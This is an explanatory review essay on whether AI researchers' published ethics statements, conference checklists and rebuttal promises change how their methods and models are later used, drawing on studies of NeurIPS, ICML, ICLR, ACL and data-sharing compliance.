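# Researchers' Published Ethical Commitments and Their Effect on How AI Is Deployed

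## What researchers promise in print, and what would count as an effect

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) publish much of their work as papers at large annual conferences. The best known include NeurIPS (short for Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (its counterpart for "learning representations") and the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Authors often release code, data or a trained model with the paper, and anyone can then build on it, including companies and public agencies the authors have never dealt with. Many authors therefore state in print how people should and should not use their work. A *published commitment* is a public statement by researchers of what they will or will not do, or what users of their work must or must not do. *Downstream practice* is what other researchers,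 companies and public agencies do with a published method, model or dataset. It is unclear whether a few sentences at the end of a paper can influence downstream practice.

### The forms a commitment takes

Many papers contain an *ethics statement*, a passage about the possible harms of the work and the authors' response to them. The statement may do no more than predict a harm, such as higher error rates for some groups of people. It becomes a commitment only if it also says what the authors or their users will do about that harm.

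Checklist answers, which authors give when they submit a paper, are shorter and more formal. Each answer is a claim about the paper or the research behind it. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for ACL conferences, asks authors whether they used other people's data and models in line with the intended use, and whether they specified an intended use for what they created. A "yes" goes on record, and a reviewer can check it against the paper.

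Some authors make promises about what they will do, such as delete a set of photographs by a certain date or keep a model private. One of the clearest examples in the conferences' own rules concerns anonymity rather than harm. Authors who submit through ACL Rolling Review can make a binding commitment not to post a version of the paper under their own names until reviewing ends, and the organisers reject the paper if the authors break the commitment. That commitment has a named act, an end date, somebody who can check and a penalty, whereas a promise to "monitor misuse" has at most a named act.

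Researchers place the duty on the user when they attach a licence or restrict a release. A licence term that forbids named uses is called a *behavioural-use clause*. In the code of ethics in its handbook, NeurIPS (2026) tells authors who release data or models to attach a licence that covers intended use and limitations. For models with a high risk of misuse, it recommends safeguards such as requiring users to accept a code of conduct before they get access. Finally, researchers from many institutions sign joint pledges that are not tied to a single paper, such as a refusal to work on a certain kind of weapon, and these pledges bind only the signers.

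### A principle is not a commitment

Imagine a paper that presents a new face-recognition model, one that works unusually well in poor light. Its authors might write either of these sentences:

> We believe that face recognition must respect people's privacy.

> We will give the trained model only to university researchers who agree in writing not to identify people in public places with it.

The sentence about privacy is a *principle*, meaning a value that names no action anyone could check. A police force that ran the model on street cameras all day could endorse it in good faith. The sentence about university researchers is a *commitment*, because someone could check it by asking for the list of recipients and the signed agreements. It limits what both the authors and the recipients may do with the model.

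Many real sentences fall between the two. "Users should not apply this model to surveillance" names a use the authors rule out, so it counts as a commitment, but it is a weak one because they have not defined surveillance. A shop that uses the model to recognise returning customers could deny that this is surveillance.

### How peer review works

Conferences can ask for statements of this kind because they decide what to publish. In peer review, authors submit a paper without their names on it, and several other researchers assess it. The authors then answer the reviews in a written *rebuttal*, and the conference accepts or rejects the paper. If it is accepted, they prepare the *final version*, or "camera-ready".

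A reviewer who sees an ethical problem can raise an *ethics flag*, which sends the paper to a separate group of ethics reviewers. In a review of its 2021 ethics process, NeurIPS listed biometric surveillance among the topics on which authors had not reflected enough, so the imagined face-recognition paper might well be flagged. At NeurIPS and ICML, ethics reviewers can only comment, but the program chairs, who run each year's selection, may reject a paper on ethical grounds in extreme cases.

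Conference rules on revision determine where authors make promises. NeurIPS does not let authors upload a revised paper during the rebuttal, so an author who accepts a criticism can only promise to act on it later. ICML has the same rule, and if a paper is accepted, its authors may ignore the changes reviewers suggested. ICLR lets authors revise the paper during the discussion, so reviewers can see the changes before they decide. ICML has also made checking easier for outsiders. It announced in its 2026 call for papers that it would publish the originally submitted text of every accepted paper beside the final version, along with the reviews and the rebuttal.

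### How conferences came to ask for statements

The idea of using peer review to address the harms of computing goes back to a group of young academics and industry researchers in the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues first made the proposal in 2018 and republished it in *It's Time to Do Something* (2021). They argued that computer scientists habitually advertised the benefits of their work and left out the harms, much as if medical researchers wrote up treatments without side effects. They wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals cover negative impacts as well as positive ones, supported by citations. As a first rule of thumb, they suggested covering any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

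If a sound paper would do more harm than good, they wanted its authors to describe technologies or policies that could offset the harm, but they did not want conferences to reject it for that reason. They also wanted the profession to count a record of harmful projects against a researcher in hiring and promotion, as it already does with plagiarism. They were stricter about grant proposals because they thought taxpayers should not pay for research that hurts them.

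Hecht and colleagues hypothesized that disclosing potential harms would give researchers a reason to change what they build. They foresaw that some authors would paste in boilerplate, but thought even that would improve on papers that almost never mentioned harm. They may be right that it would make papers more candid, but a field can become more candid about harm without changing what it builds.

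NeurIPS adopted a version of the idea in 2020, when its call for papers required all authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work," covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, good and bad. Those whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate, but that a paper could not be rejected on the statement alone. NeurIPS also introduced the ethics flag that year, and the program chairs rejected a few papers that reviewers had flagged.

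The computer scientist Michael Littman told the technology news site VentureBeat, in *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), that norms for the NeurIPS impact statements were "not yet well established" and would take several conferences to form. ICLR followed with a code of ethics for its 2021 meeting. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) welcomed both moves in a report on publication norms, but warned that impact statements could become an "ethics stamp" on badly conceived research if researchers wrote them only after finishing the work.

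The stand-alone statement lasted one year at NeurIPS. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, that year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained that authors had asked for more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in where to discuss it. The chairs therefore replaced the statement with a checklist that also covered reproducibility and research ethics, and they put it in the document template so that authors would see the questions while writing. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable", and a "no" was not a ground for rejection.

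In 2020 the impact section did not count towards the page limit, but from 2021 any discussion of harm did. Beygelzimer and colleagues raised the limit from eight pages to nine and urged authors to use the extra room for societal impact, but authors could still fill it with experiments. NeurIPS (2021) presented the checklist as a consolidation of the 2020 effort. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the 2020 statements, which averaged 169 words, and said NeurIPS had removed the requirement. Both descriptions are fair, because NeurIPS kept the question about impact but no longer required a separate section.

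By 2026 the main venues had gone separate ways.

| Venue | What authors must supply | What they may add | If they have little to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist, published with the paper | A discussion of negative impacts anywhere in the paper, within the page limit | "No" is typically not a ground for rejection |
| ICML 2026 | An impact statement, outside the page limit | A fuller discussion | In many cases a stock sentence from the organisers is enough |
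| ICLR 2027 (papers submitted in September 2026) | An acknowledgement of the code of ethics, and a statement on the use of AI tools | An ethics statement of up to one page | Authors who see no ethical issue can leave the statement out |
| ACL Rolling Review, 2026 | A section on limitations, and a checklist | A section on ethical considerations | "No" is acceptable with a justification |

ICML has kept the 2020 NeurIPS wording almost intact, but it lets authors copy a prepared statement instead of discussing specific consequences. The statement says that their work has many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". The organisers warn that this choice will be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper. ICLR's ethics statement is optional, as it was for the 2026 meeting. For 2027, ICLR has added a compulsory statement on AI tools, so authors must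 now account for their own use of AI but not for what others might do with the AI they publish.

None of the four venues requires authors to promise anything about the later use of their work, though NeurIPS comes close with its advice on licences and controlled release. Authors can meet every requirement in the table with forecasts, principles and disclosures. The firmer limits on the face-recognition paper come from NeurIPS, which states in its code of ethics that surveillance should not be used to predict a person's race, gender or sexuality. NeurIPS also reserves the right to investigate breaches of the code, even after publication, and to revoke a paper's published status.

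### Three tests of an effect

People who say that a commitment "worked" may mean different things, which three tests distinguish. A commitment passes the *keeping test* if the people who made it did what they said. It passes the *heeding test* if others noticed it and acted on it. It passes the *difference test* if the outcome differed from the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if nobody had made the commitment.

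The authors who promised to give their model only to university researchers with a signed agreement might, after three years, have sent it to thirty university groups, collected a signed agreement from each and turned everyone else away. They would then have kept their promise, and anyone with access to their files could confirm it in an afternoon.

Whether others heeded the authors is a separate question. One of the thirty groups may have breached its agreement by running the model on footage from a railway station. The promise also covers only the trained model. The paper describes the method well enough for a competent engineer to train another one, and a camera company that never signed an agreement could do so without breaching one. A manager at a second company who reads the authors' condition and cancels a street-camera product because of it has heeded them, but one who had already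 cancelled the product to save money has not, even though the company's conduct suits the authors just as well.

If the university had barred any wider release from the start, because the people in the training photographs had agreed only to academic use, the authors would have turned the police away with or without the printed sentence. They would pass the keeping test, but the sentence would have made no difference to who got the model. The easiest promises to keep are those that rule out something nobody was going to do, so a high rate of kept promises may partly reflect how little the authors promised. A broken promise can also have a large effect, as when authors refuse nine police forces because of it before giving in to a tenth.

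A commitment could also have an effect that outsiders never see, if the authors drop a feature while working out what they can honestly promise. The timing of conference submission makes this harder. Prunkl and colleagues point out that a project is complete by the time its authors submit the paper, whereas university ethics boards and funders step in much earlier. Prunkl and colleagues thought the success of the NeurIPS requirement "by no means guaranteed".

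The difference test is the hard one, because nobody can publish the same paper both with and without a commitment and compare the results. Researchers can instead compare papers that carry commitments with papers that do not. Suppose police forces adopted 15 of 100 face-recognition models released without conditions, and 5 of 100 released with them. The gap of ten could come from the conditions or from differences between authors. Those who write careful conditions may already work on less marketable problems, belong to stricter universities, or openly object to police work. If police forces would have adopted only five of their models anyway, the conditions had no effect. Secrecy is a second difficulty, since companies and agencies often do not disclose which published research their systems use. An agency that uses a model against its licence has an extra reason not to disclose it, so hidden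 uses will tend to be more common among papers with conditions, making the conditions look more effective than they are. Random assignment would deal with the differences between authors, but not with the secrecy. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing, and it could in principle ask a random half of its authors for an explicit promise.

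## Writing about harms, and whether it changes the authors' plans

Hecht and colleagues hypothesized that researchers who had to disclose harms would start to build different things. Several steps must go right for that to happen. Consider again the researchers who built a face-recognition model that works well in poor light, now asked by a conference about its negative impacts. They have to write about their own model rather than paste in a sentence that would suit any paper. While writing, they have to notice a danger they had not already thought of, perhaps that police could use the model to identify people at a night-time protest. They have to see this as partly their own problem and be willing and able to act on it, for example by training on different data, dropping a feature or keeping the trained model private.

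Readers can learn little about most of these steps from the published text. Authors who had worried about protests from the start would write a thoughtful statement, but writing it would not have changed their plans. Authors alarmed enough to abandon the project would never publish a statement. Researchers who read and classify many statements can find out whether authors wrote about harm, but not whether their plans changed.

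The main weakness of these statements is timing, since most projects are finished by the time researchers write them. Training on different data at that stage would mean repeating months of work and probably missing the conference. Researchers can still keep a model private or attach a licence, and they can choose their next project differently. If late statements have any effect, it should therefore show up more in release terms and later projects than in the paper itself.

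### What authors wrote in 2020

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 NeurIPS 2020 papers. The median length was 138 words, and a few very long statements raised the mean to 169. The shortest statements were two words ("Not applicable"). The longest, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on its ethical analysis.

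About 10% of authors opted out by writing that a statement did not apply to them. Ashurst and colleagues counted any statement over 60 words as a real attempt and read each of the 361 shorter ones. They found 74 of these ambiguous, so the true share could be between 7% and 11%. Opt-out rates varied much more between subfields than between universities and companies.

| Subfield, NeurIPS 2020 | Opted out | Mean length in words |
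|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of the theorists wrote a statement even though NeurIPS let them skip it. It is less reassuring that statements in computer vision, the field that produces face recognition, averaged 166 words, compared with 223 in natural language processing even without the GPT-3 paper.

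A long statement can discuss only benefits, so Ashurst and colleagues also counted positive and negative words. On average, synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. One in five statements contained no synonym of "negative". The researchers call the count a crude proxy, since an author can describe a harm without using any word on the list.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, closely read a random 300 of the statements. Efficiency came up in 30% of them, often as good in itself, with no link to anyone outside the field. Bias or fairness came up in 24%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and jobs and productivity in 6%. These figures include favourable mentions, so an author who expected a method to protect privacy counts the same as one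 who feared surveillance. The share of authors who named a harm to privacy must therefore be lower than 19%.

Many of the warnings were generic. One team described the benefits of its work, noted that any reinforcement learning method might have military uses, and added, "Our work is no exception." Every paper in that subfield could include the same sentence, so writing it probably didn't teach the authors much about their own method.

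Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked at whom authors held responsible for preventing harm. In 24% of the statements, authors indicated who was responsible, and in another 7% they recommended action without indicating who should take it. The remaining two-thirds did neither. Authors often pointed to those closer to the finished product, such as practitioners, system designers and companies, though some pointed to policymakers or to researchers in general. A few took on a task themselves, such as joining policy discussions about their technology. An author who recommends that practitioners check their data for bias leaves that work to others and has no reason to change the project.

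Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors had probably written their statements near the end of the research, because the statements described impacts in retrospect. The 2020 authors had some excuse, because many projects were already well advanced when NeurIPS announced the requirement.

### Newer statements and checklists

Later authors had more warning and more examples to learn from, but they do not seem to have engaged more deeply. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined research on software that generates or analyses music. The field's main conference, the International Society for Music Information Retrieval conference (ISMIR), offered authors an optional extra page for ethics in 2024. Only 37 of 133 papers used it. Six of those reported only that a university ethics board had approved the study, and two more did not discuss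 ethical implications either. That left 29 papers, or 22%, with any discussion of possible harm. These papers did discuss dangers specific to their field, including copyright infringement (13 papers) and the loss of work for musicians and sound engineers (eight papers).

A neighbouring conference, New Interfaces for Musical Expression (NIME), makes the statement compulsory. Barnett and colleagues found that 49 of the 50 NIME papers from 2024 and 2025 that mentioned AI methods had one. However, NIME's instructions cover funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, and most authors addressed only those points. A conference can evidently get nearly all authors to write a statement, but they will mostly cover what the instructions list.

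Barnett and colleagues also chose 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen contained an ethics statement, but only two raised copyright infringement as a possible harm. One team had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify to train its model, and used its ethics statement to argue that this was legal. Barnett and colleagues suspect that companies are wary of even acknowledging the copyright problem, which would give some authors a reason to leave out a harm they clearly see.

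Barnett and colleagues suggest that conferences collect ethics statements when authors register their abstracts, a week before the full paper is due. This might reduce last-minute writing, but a week is too short to redesign a study.

The largest recent body of evidence comes from the checklists that the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP), an ACL meeting, published for its accepted papers in 2025. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) used a language model to extract 73,922 answers from 3,214 checklists. They compared 2,911 items with the originals by hand and found three errors.

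Every author had to say whether their paper discussed potential risks. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% dismissed the question, a figure that apparently combines "no" with "not applicable". They counted 223 "no" answers among the 1,809 papers in the main track, about 12%, so most of the 53% must have chosen "not applicable". That is a stronger claim than "no", because the author is denying that there was anything to discuss rather than admitting to leaving something out.

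Authors who answer "no" to a question are supposed to explain why. Across the whole main-track checklist, 45% of these explanations were blank or no longer than ten words. As Jinnath and Zhao concede, word count is a poor test of quality, because a short explanation can be adequate. Blank explanations are harder to defend, and they were most common on the question about risks, at 17%, compared with 3% on the question about the authors' own use of AI assistants.

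Some of the "yes" answers are also unreliable. Some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses. In 281 main-track checklists, or 15.5% of the track (the paper's abstract gives 6%), authors contradicted themselves, for instance by saying they had not used or created any data or software and then saying they had documented it. Jinnath and Zhao believe the authors knew that EMNLP would publish their answers, which suggests that publicity alone does not make people answer carefully.

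The 53% is not directly comparable with the 10% who opted out at NeurIPS, so the difference doesn't show that researchers have stopped caring. The two conferences serve different fields, and the figures measure different things. The EMNLP question is only about risks. NeurIPS asked for both positive and negative outcomes, but Ashurst and colleagues did not count authors as opting out if they wrote more than 60 words about benefits and nothing about harms.

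### What authors say the exercise did to them

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, ran an online survey while the NeurIPS requirement was new. Fifty researchers replied, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper that year. The vast majority of those had spent less than two hours on the broader impact statement, and 84% had written it with their co-authors and no outside help. More than three-quarters thought the statement had not affected the decision on their paper.

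Some respondents were scornful. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. Others valued the thinking more than the text, and one remarked that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research". The respondents were 50 volunteers, who cannot represent everyone who wrote the more than 9,000 submissions. Two hours may be enough to notice a danger but leaves little time to address it, and Abuhamad and Rheault give no figure for how many authors changed anything about their project.

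For *That's important, but...* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists at North American research universities, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences, but none did so unless a grant application, an ethics board or a conference required it.

This finding partly supports the requirements, since the forms prompted thought that might not otherwise have happened. But researchers did this thinking when they filled in the forms. One participant said a conference statement makes people consider society "when they are writing", rather than "when they are designing studies".

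The participants gave several reasons for not starting earlier. They knew of no method they trusted, and they felt pressure to publish quickly. Some relied on their university's ethics board, although under US rules these boards are supposed to protect the people who take part in a study and not to consider wider effects on society. Others assumed that research with good aims would do little harm, or that their prototypes were too far from real use. One participant had worked on a computer-vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, and believed this was roughly why the project was funded. If so, a better form would not have helped, because the funder wanted the use that others would call a harm.

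The same researchers did change course once something had gone wrong. Eighteen of the 20 had seen their work produce unintended consequences, and 13 said that the experience had affected later decisions. Three of them had dropped a project or an idea. One had switched research topics after reading Reddit comments about the work. Another recalled an adviser who turned down an idea at the start of a doctorate because it could have harmful uses. The statements are meant to prompt this kind of decision, but the adviser made it without one, before anyone had invested in the project.

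Deng, Barocas and Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers...*, interviewed 25 researchers with experience in industry. Many thought that the teams who turn research into products should deal with the harms, partly because researchers often do not learn what those teams do with their work. Without being prompted by a form, one junior researcher had worried that people under 18 would misuse a face-swapping method, but said nothing so as not to spoil a manager's excitement.

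Deng and colleagues then designed and tested a remedy, a long questionnaire in which researchers consider whom their work might affect, how it could go wrong and what they could do about it. Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company had a week to complete it for a project they were working on, and spent 81 minutes on average. Twelve of the projects were still in their early or middle stages. Twelve of the fifteen interns agreed that the exercise had convinced them, or further convinced them, to consider the negative impact of their research.

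One of the 15 interns, who was building technology for blind people, had assumed that such work could have no negative impact. While filling in the questionnaire, the intern found consequences they had never considered and planned to change the design. This is what Hecht and colleagues hoped would happen, and it came in the middle of a project. But it is a single case, the intern reported only an intention, and nobody checked whether the design changed. There was also no comparison group of interns who simply spent 81 minutes thinking about their projects. The interns had more trouble identifying remedies than harms, and rated the questionnaire as less helpful for mitigation than for spotting negative impacts.

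### An experiment with a code of ethics

Unlike surveys and interviews, a controlled experiment can compare people who received ethical guidance with similar people who did not. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports such an experiment on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. The researchers recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers, and asked each to imagine joining a company as a lead developer. A random half learned that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The control group learned only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards.

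Everyone then worked through 11 scenarios, most based on dilemmas that programmers had posted online. In one, a developer could either download company data to a personal hard drive to continue work at home or stay late at the office. Participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups in any scenario, among either students or professionals.

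Some scenarios left little room for the code to change answers, such as the one in which 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at the office. In others the groups differed, but too few people took part to tell whether the difference was real. In the scenario on collecting user data, 59% of the professionals who had seen the code chose the second option, against 46% of the controls. Among students the figures were 52% and 35%. A 95% confidence interval for the professionals' 13-point gap runs from about −6 to 32 points. With 11 scenarios, gaps like these can easily arise by chance, but the experiment cannot rule out a moderate effect.

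Participants in the control group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment measured only what the text of the code adds to a general appeal. Earlier experiments outside software development had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people who had a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect.

Writing an ethics statement for one's own project is very different from what the participants in this experiment did. They read general rules that somebody else had written and applied them to an invented company, whereas an author has to write the text, and about a project the author knows better than anyone. People may think harder when they have to write than when they skim a code, and the experiment did not test that. But the participants could also pick the more ethical option without missing a deadline or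 annoying a manager. If guidance does little to change answers on a questionnaire, there is not much reason to expect it to change decisions that have such consequences.

The clearest difference in the data from McNamara and colleagues was between students who mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal and those who did not. One scenario resembled the scandal, in which engineers programmed cars to pollute less whenever they detected an official test. Nineteen students mentioned it when asked whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. The researchers did not control who knew about the scandal, so the students who did may have been more attentive or scrupulous to begin with. Still, the result fits with the interviews by Do and colleagues, whose participants changed their plans after a concrete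 failure. Do and colleagues recommend collecting cases of research that went wrong, so that others can learn from them before their own research fails.

A direct test would randomly assign some researchers to write about harms at the start of a project, then compare what they built and released with the work of researchers who did not. Deng and colleagues propose comparing only the impact statements of researchers who use their questionnaire with those of researchers who don't. That would measure the quality of the statements, but not whether anyone changed their plans.

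### Principles without penalties

Several critics think better wording would not help. Brent Mittelstadt, in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), compared AI development with medicine. Doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have a long tradition of professional norms and tested ways of applying them, and can lose their licence for serious misconduct. AI developers have no equivalent, so Mittelstadt saw little reason to expect that principles borrowed from medical ethics would work as well for them. Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 sets of guidelines in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020) and similarly concluded that breaking them usually has no consequences, while commercial incentives encourage developers to do so. Luke Munn went further in *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2022) and argued that the principles are too vague to apply, disconnected from how companies and universities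 work, and unenforceable.

They share the argument that developers will do what is rewarded. A principle such as fairness has several meanings, and a developer can adopt the most convenient one. Developers are rewarded for publishing papers and selling products, and they are not penalized for ignoring the principle. Hagendorff cited the ACM experiment as evidence that codes have almost no effect on what developers do, but the experiment is too limited to show that. In it, McNamara and colleagues detected no effect on hypothetical choices in a small sample, and they did not observe anyone's conduct at work.

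The content analyses support the critics better than the experiment does. Conferences seldom penalise weak answers, and many authors give them. But the critics' argument does not explain why three-quarters of the NeurIPS theorists wrote a statement they were free to skip. It is also unclear whether penalties would make authors think more. Almost every NIME paper includes a statement, but most of those statements do only what the conference's instructions ask. A conference can penalise authors for a missing statement far more easily than for a thoughtless one, and penalising them for admitting risks would encourage them to admit less.

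Defenders of ethics statements reply that writing them trains researchers to pay attention to harm. Nanayakkara and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that earlier research had found that influential machine learning papers almost never discussed harm to society, whereas the 2020 authors as a group covered a wide range of consequences. They add that an author who has had to consider the risks is less likely to be negligent. The interns' answers to Deng and colleagues also support this view. But if attention became a habit, researchers should by now be thinking about harm before a form requires it, and Do and colleagues found nobody who did. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) reports interviews in which researchers did not bring up the broader ethical concerns of their work, and 12 of them believed it would have no influence on how users see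 communication between people. Both groups were small, and neither study compared researchers who had written many statements with researchers who had written none. Statements may still build a habit, but there is little evidence that they do.

The other reply is that a statement creates a record to which people can hold the authors. Records do have uses. Jinnath and Zhao, for example, could count the blank explanations only because EMNLP had published the checklists. But readers can hold authors to a record only if it contains a commitment. In *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper with a NeurIPS checklist, the authors answered "no" to the question about societal impacts and explained, "We did not address any negative societal impacts." This answer is honest and complies with the rules, but it doesn't commit the authors to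 anything.

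## How often authors keep the promises they publish

Other authors do commit themselves. Suppose the researchers with the face-recognition model make two promises in their paper: to release the code that trained it, and never to sell a company a licence to use it. A simple model treats their choice as a comparison of costs and benefits. An author keeps a promise when

*C* < *p* × *L* + *G*

Here *C* is what the author gives up to keep the promise, *p* is the chance of being caught breaking it, *L* is the author's loss if caught, and *G* is what the author gains from keeping it, such as citations, goodwill or a clear conscience. All the numbers in this example are invented.

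| | Release the code | Refuse a commercial licence |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of keeping the promise (*C*) | $2,000 of work | $200,000 in lost fees |
| Chance of getting caught (*p*) | 50% | 10% |
| Loss if caught (*L*) | $3,000 | $300,000 |
| Gain from keeping it (*G*) | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| *p* × *L* + *G* | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| Outcome | Kept | Broken |

The researchers release the code, but the benefit to them barely exceeds the cost. If the student who wrote it left and tidying it up cost $3,000, they would break that promise too. They sell the licence because the fee is large and such deals are usually confidential. They would refuse if the chance of getting caught rose from 10% to more than 60%, or if a clear conscience were worth more than $170,000 to them.

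The model leaves out forgetfulness, which probably accounts for many broken promises. It also leaves out timing. Authors who promise work to win over a reviewer get their reward when the conference accepts the paper, before they have to do the work. A promise to refuse something is different because it requires nothing until somebody makes an offer.

### How far other promises can stand in for ethical ones

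Few studies have tracked whether researchers keep their ethical promises. The closest measured evidence covers promises to revise papers, share data and release code. Some of the researchers who make these promises publish at the same conferences as researchers who write ethics statements. Their record gives some idea of how seriously researchers take a written promise that nobody enforces.

The rates for data-sharing promises do not carry over to ethical ones. Sharing data takes work, so a busy author breaks that promise by doing nothing, whereas an author who has promised not to license a model keeps the promise by doing nothing. This should make ethical promises of restraint more durable than promises to share. But any reader can click a link to check whether code was shared, while hardly anyone outside the team would learn of a confidential licence. Authors might also be offered money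 to license a model, perhaps $200,000, whereas nobody pays them to withhold code.

The evidence is most direct for small promises, such as adding a paragraph on misuse to the final version of a paper. It covers only what authors do themselves, not whether users comply with licence terms.

### Promises made to get a paper accepted

In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) compared what authors promised in their rebuttals with what appeared in their final papers. They used one language model to identify the commitments and another to check whether each had been fulfilled. They found 84,739 commitments in the rebuttals for 7,192 papers at ICLR 2025, nearly 12 per paper, with 59 for one paper. At EMNLP 2024 they found 4,320 commitments for 1,050 papers, about four per paper. The second model classified 24% of the ICLR commitments and 27% of the EMNLP ones as unfulfilled.

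Experiments and comparisons made up the largest share of unfulfilled commitments, 28% at ICLR and 32% at EMNLP. These take a lot of resources, and Chen and Gurevych point out that an author may have run the promised experiment and found nothing worth reporting. Promises about limitations and discussion, which would include a promised paragraph on social impact, made up 16% of unfulfilled commitments at ICLR and 18% at EMNLP, or about 4% and 5% of all commitments.

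A paragraph on limitations takes an afternoon at most, so the effort of writing it can hardly explain why authors leave it out. Chen and Gurevych suggest that authors may be saving space or avoiding attention to weaknesses. If they are avoiding attention, *G* is negative, because the author is better off without the paragraph. The same incentive would apply to a promised discussion of harm. But the audit gives only the share of broken promises in each category, not how often authors broke each kind of promise, so it doesn't show whether they drop promised limitations more often than promised experiments.

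The overall figure of 24% also depends on how reliable the language model was. In a validation exercise, three models scored between 74% and 78%, which Chen and Gurevych treat as an accuracy of about 75%. Suppose the model really was wrong a quarter of the time in both directions, so that it called 25% of kept promises broken and 25% of broken promises kept. Then

observed rate = 0.25 × (1 − true rate) + 0.75 × true rate = 0.25 + 0.5 × true rate

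Even if authors had kept every promise, the model would have classified 25% as broken. The observed 24% is lower, which would imply an impossible true rate of minus 2%. For EMNLP, the observed 27% would imply that authors broke only 4% of their promises. Other assumptions about the errors give very different estimates.

| Kept promises wrongly judged broken | Broken promises wrongly judged kept | True rate of broken promises if the observed rate is 24% |
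|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | Impossible (below zero) |
| 20% | 20% | 7% |
| 10% | 10% | 17.5% |
| 5% | 25% | 27% |
| 0% | 25% | 32% |

The impossible result shows that the validation score cannot be read as this kind of error rate. Chen and Gurevych paid annotators to assess 600 commitments, then measured how often an evaluator accepted an annotator's answer as correct. Human evaluators accepted only 73% of the answers, so a model's low score may reflect careless annotators or ambiguous promises as much as the model's mistakes. The score also does not separate false alarms from missed breaches, and the table shows how much that distinction matters. Finally, the verdicts came from a preview version of Gemini 3, which was not among the three models in the exercise.

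The definition of a promise is also a problem. The instructions to the model counted "We have added" as a commitment, and even "We push this to future work", which is closer to a refusal. Because ICLR lets authors revise during the discussion, many of the 84,739 ICLR commitments may describe finished work that was almost certain to be in the final version. If half of them did, and all of that work was in the final version, authors would have broken 48% of their other commitments.

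Rejected papers distort the rate in the opposite direction. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) counts 3,827 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, so nearly half of the 7,192 in the audit cannot have been accepted. Authors have little reason to finish promised changes for a conference that rejected their paper, and *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that concessions on ethics can be missing when authors resubmit elsewhere. The audit is good evidence that authors make many promises in rebuttals and break some of them, but it cannot establish whether they break a tenth or a third.

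Chen and Gurevych propose that conferences send authors a list of their own promises before the final version is due. For each promise, authors would say where they had fulfilled it, explain why they had not, or report a software error. The two language-model steps cost about three cents per paper. The list would remind forgetful authors and raise the chance that someone notices a breach, though it would not add a penalty. Chen and Gurevych acknowledge that authors might respond by promising less or using vaguer words. They suggest a conference could test this with a randomised trial, which would also be a rare chance to apply the difference test properly.

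### Data "available on request"

Researchers have checked another common promise more directly, by writing to authors who had offered to share their data. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022), in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined 3,556 articles published in January 2019 in 333 biomedical journals that required a data availability statement. In 1,792 of the articles, the authors had said they were willing to share their data. When Gabelica and colleagues asked them for it, only 14% replied, and about 7% provided the data.

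Authors who don't answer a request may have changed jobs or overlooked the email rather than refused. But a promise to share "on request" is still worth little to someone who gets no answer.

Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, emailed 419 authors who had said in clinical studies that their data were available on request. Of the 137 who replied, 43 said they were able and willing to share, which is 31% of those who replied but only 10% of those emailed. The abstract wrongly says that 31% "ultimately provided access". The researchers asked only whether and when the authors would share their data, and told them that the question was part of a study of data-sharing statements. A real request would have involved more work, so the true rate of sharing could well be lower than 10%.

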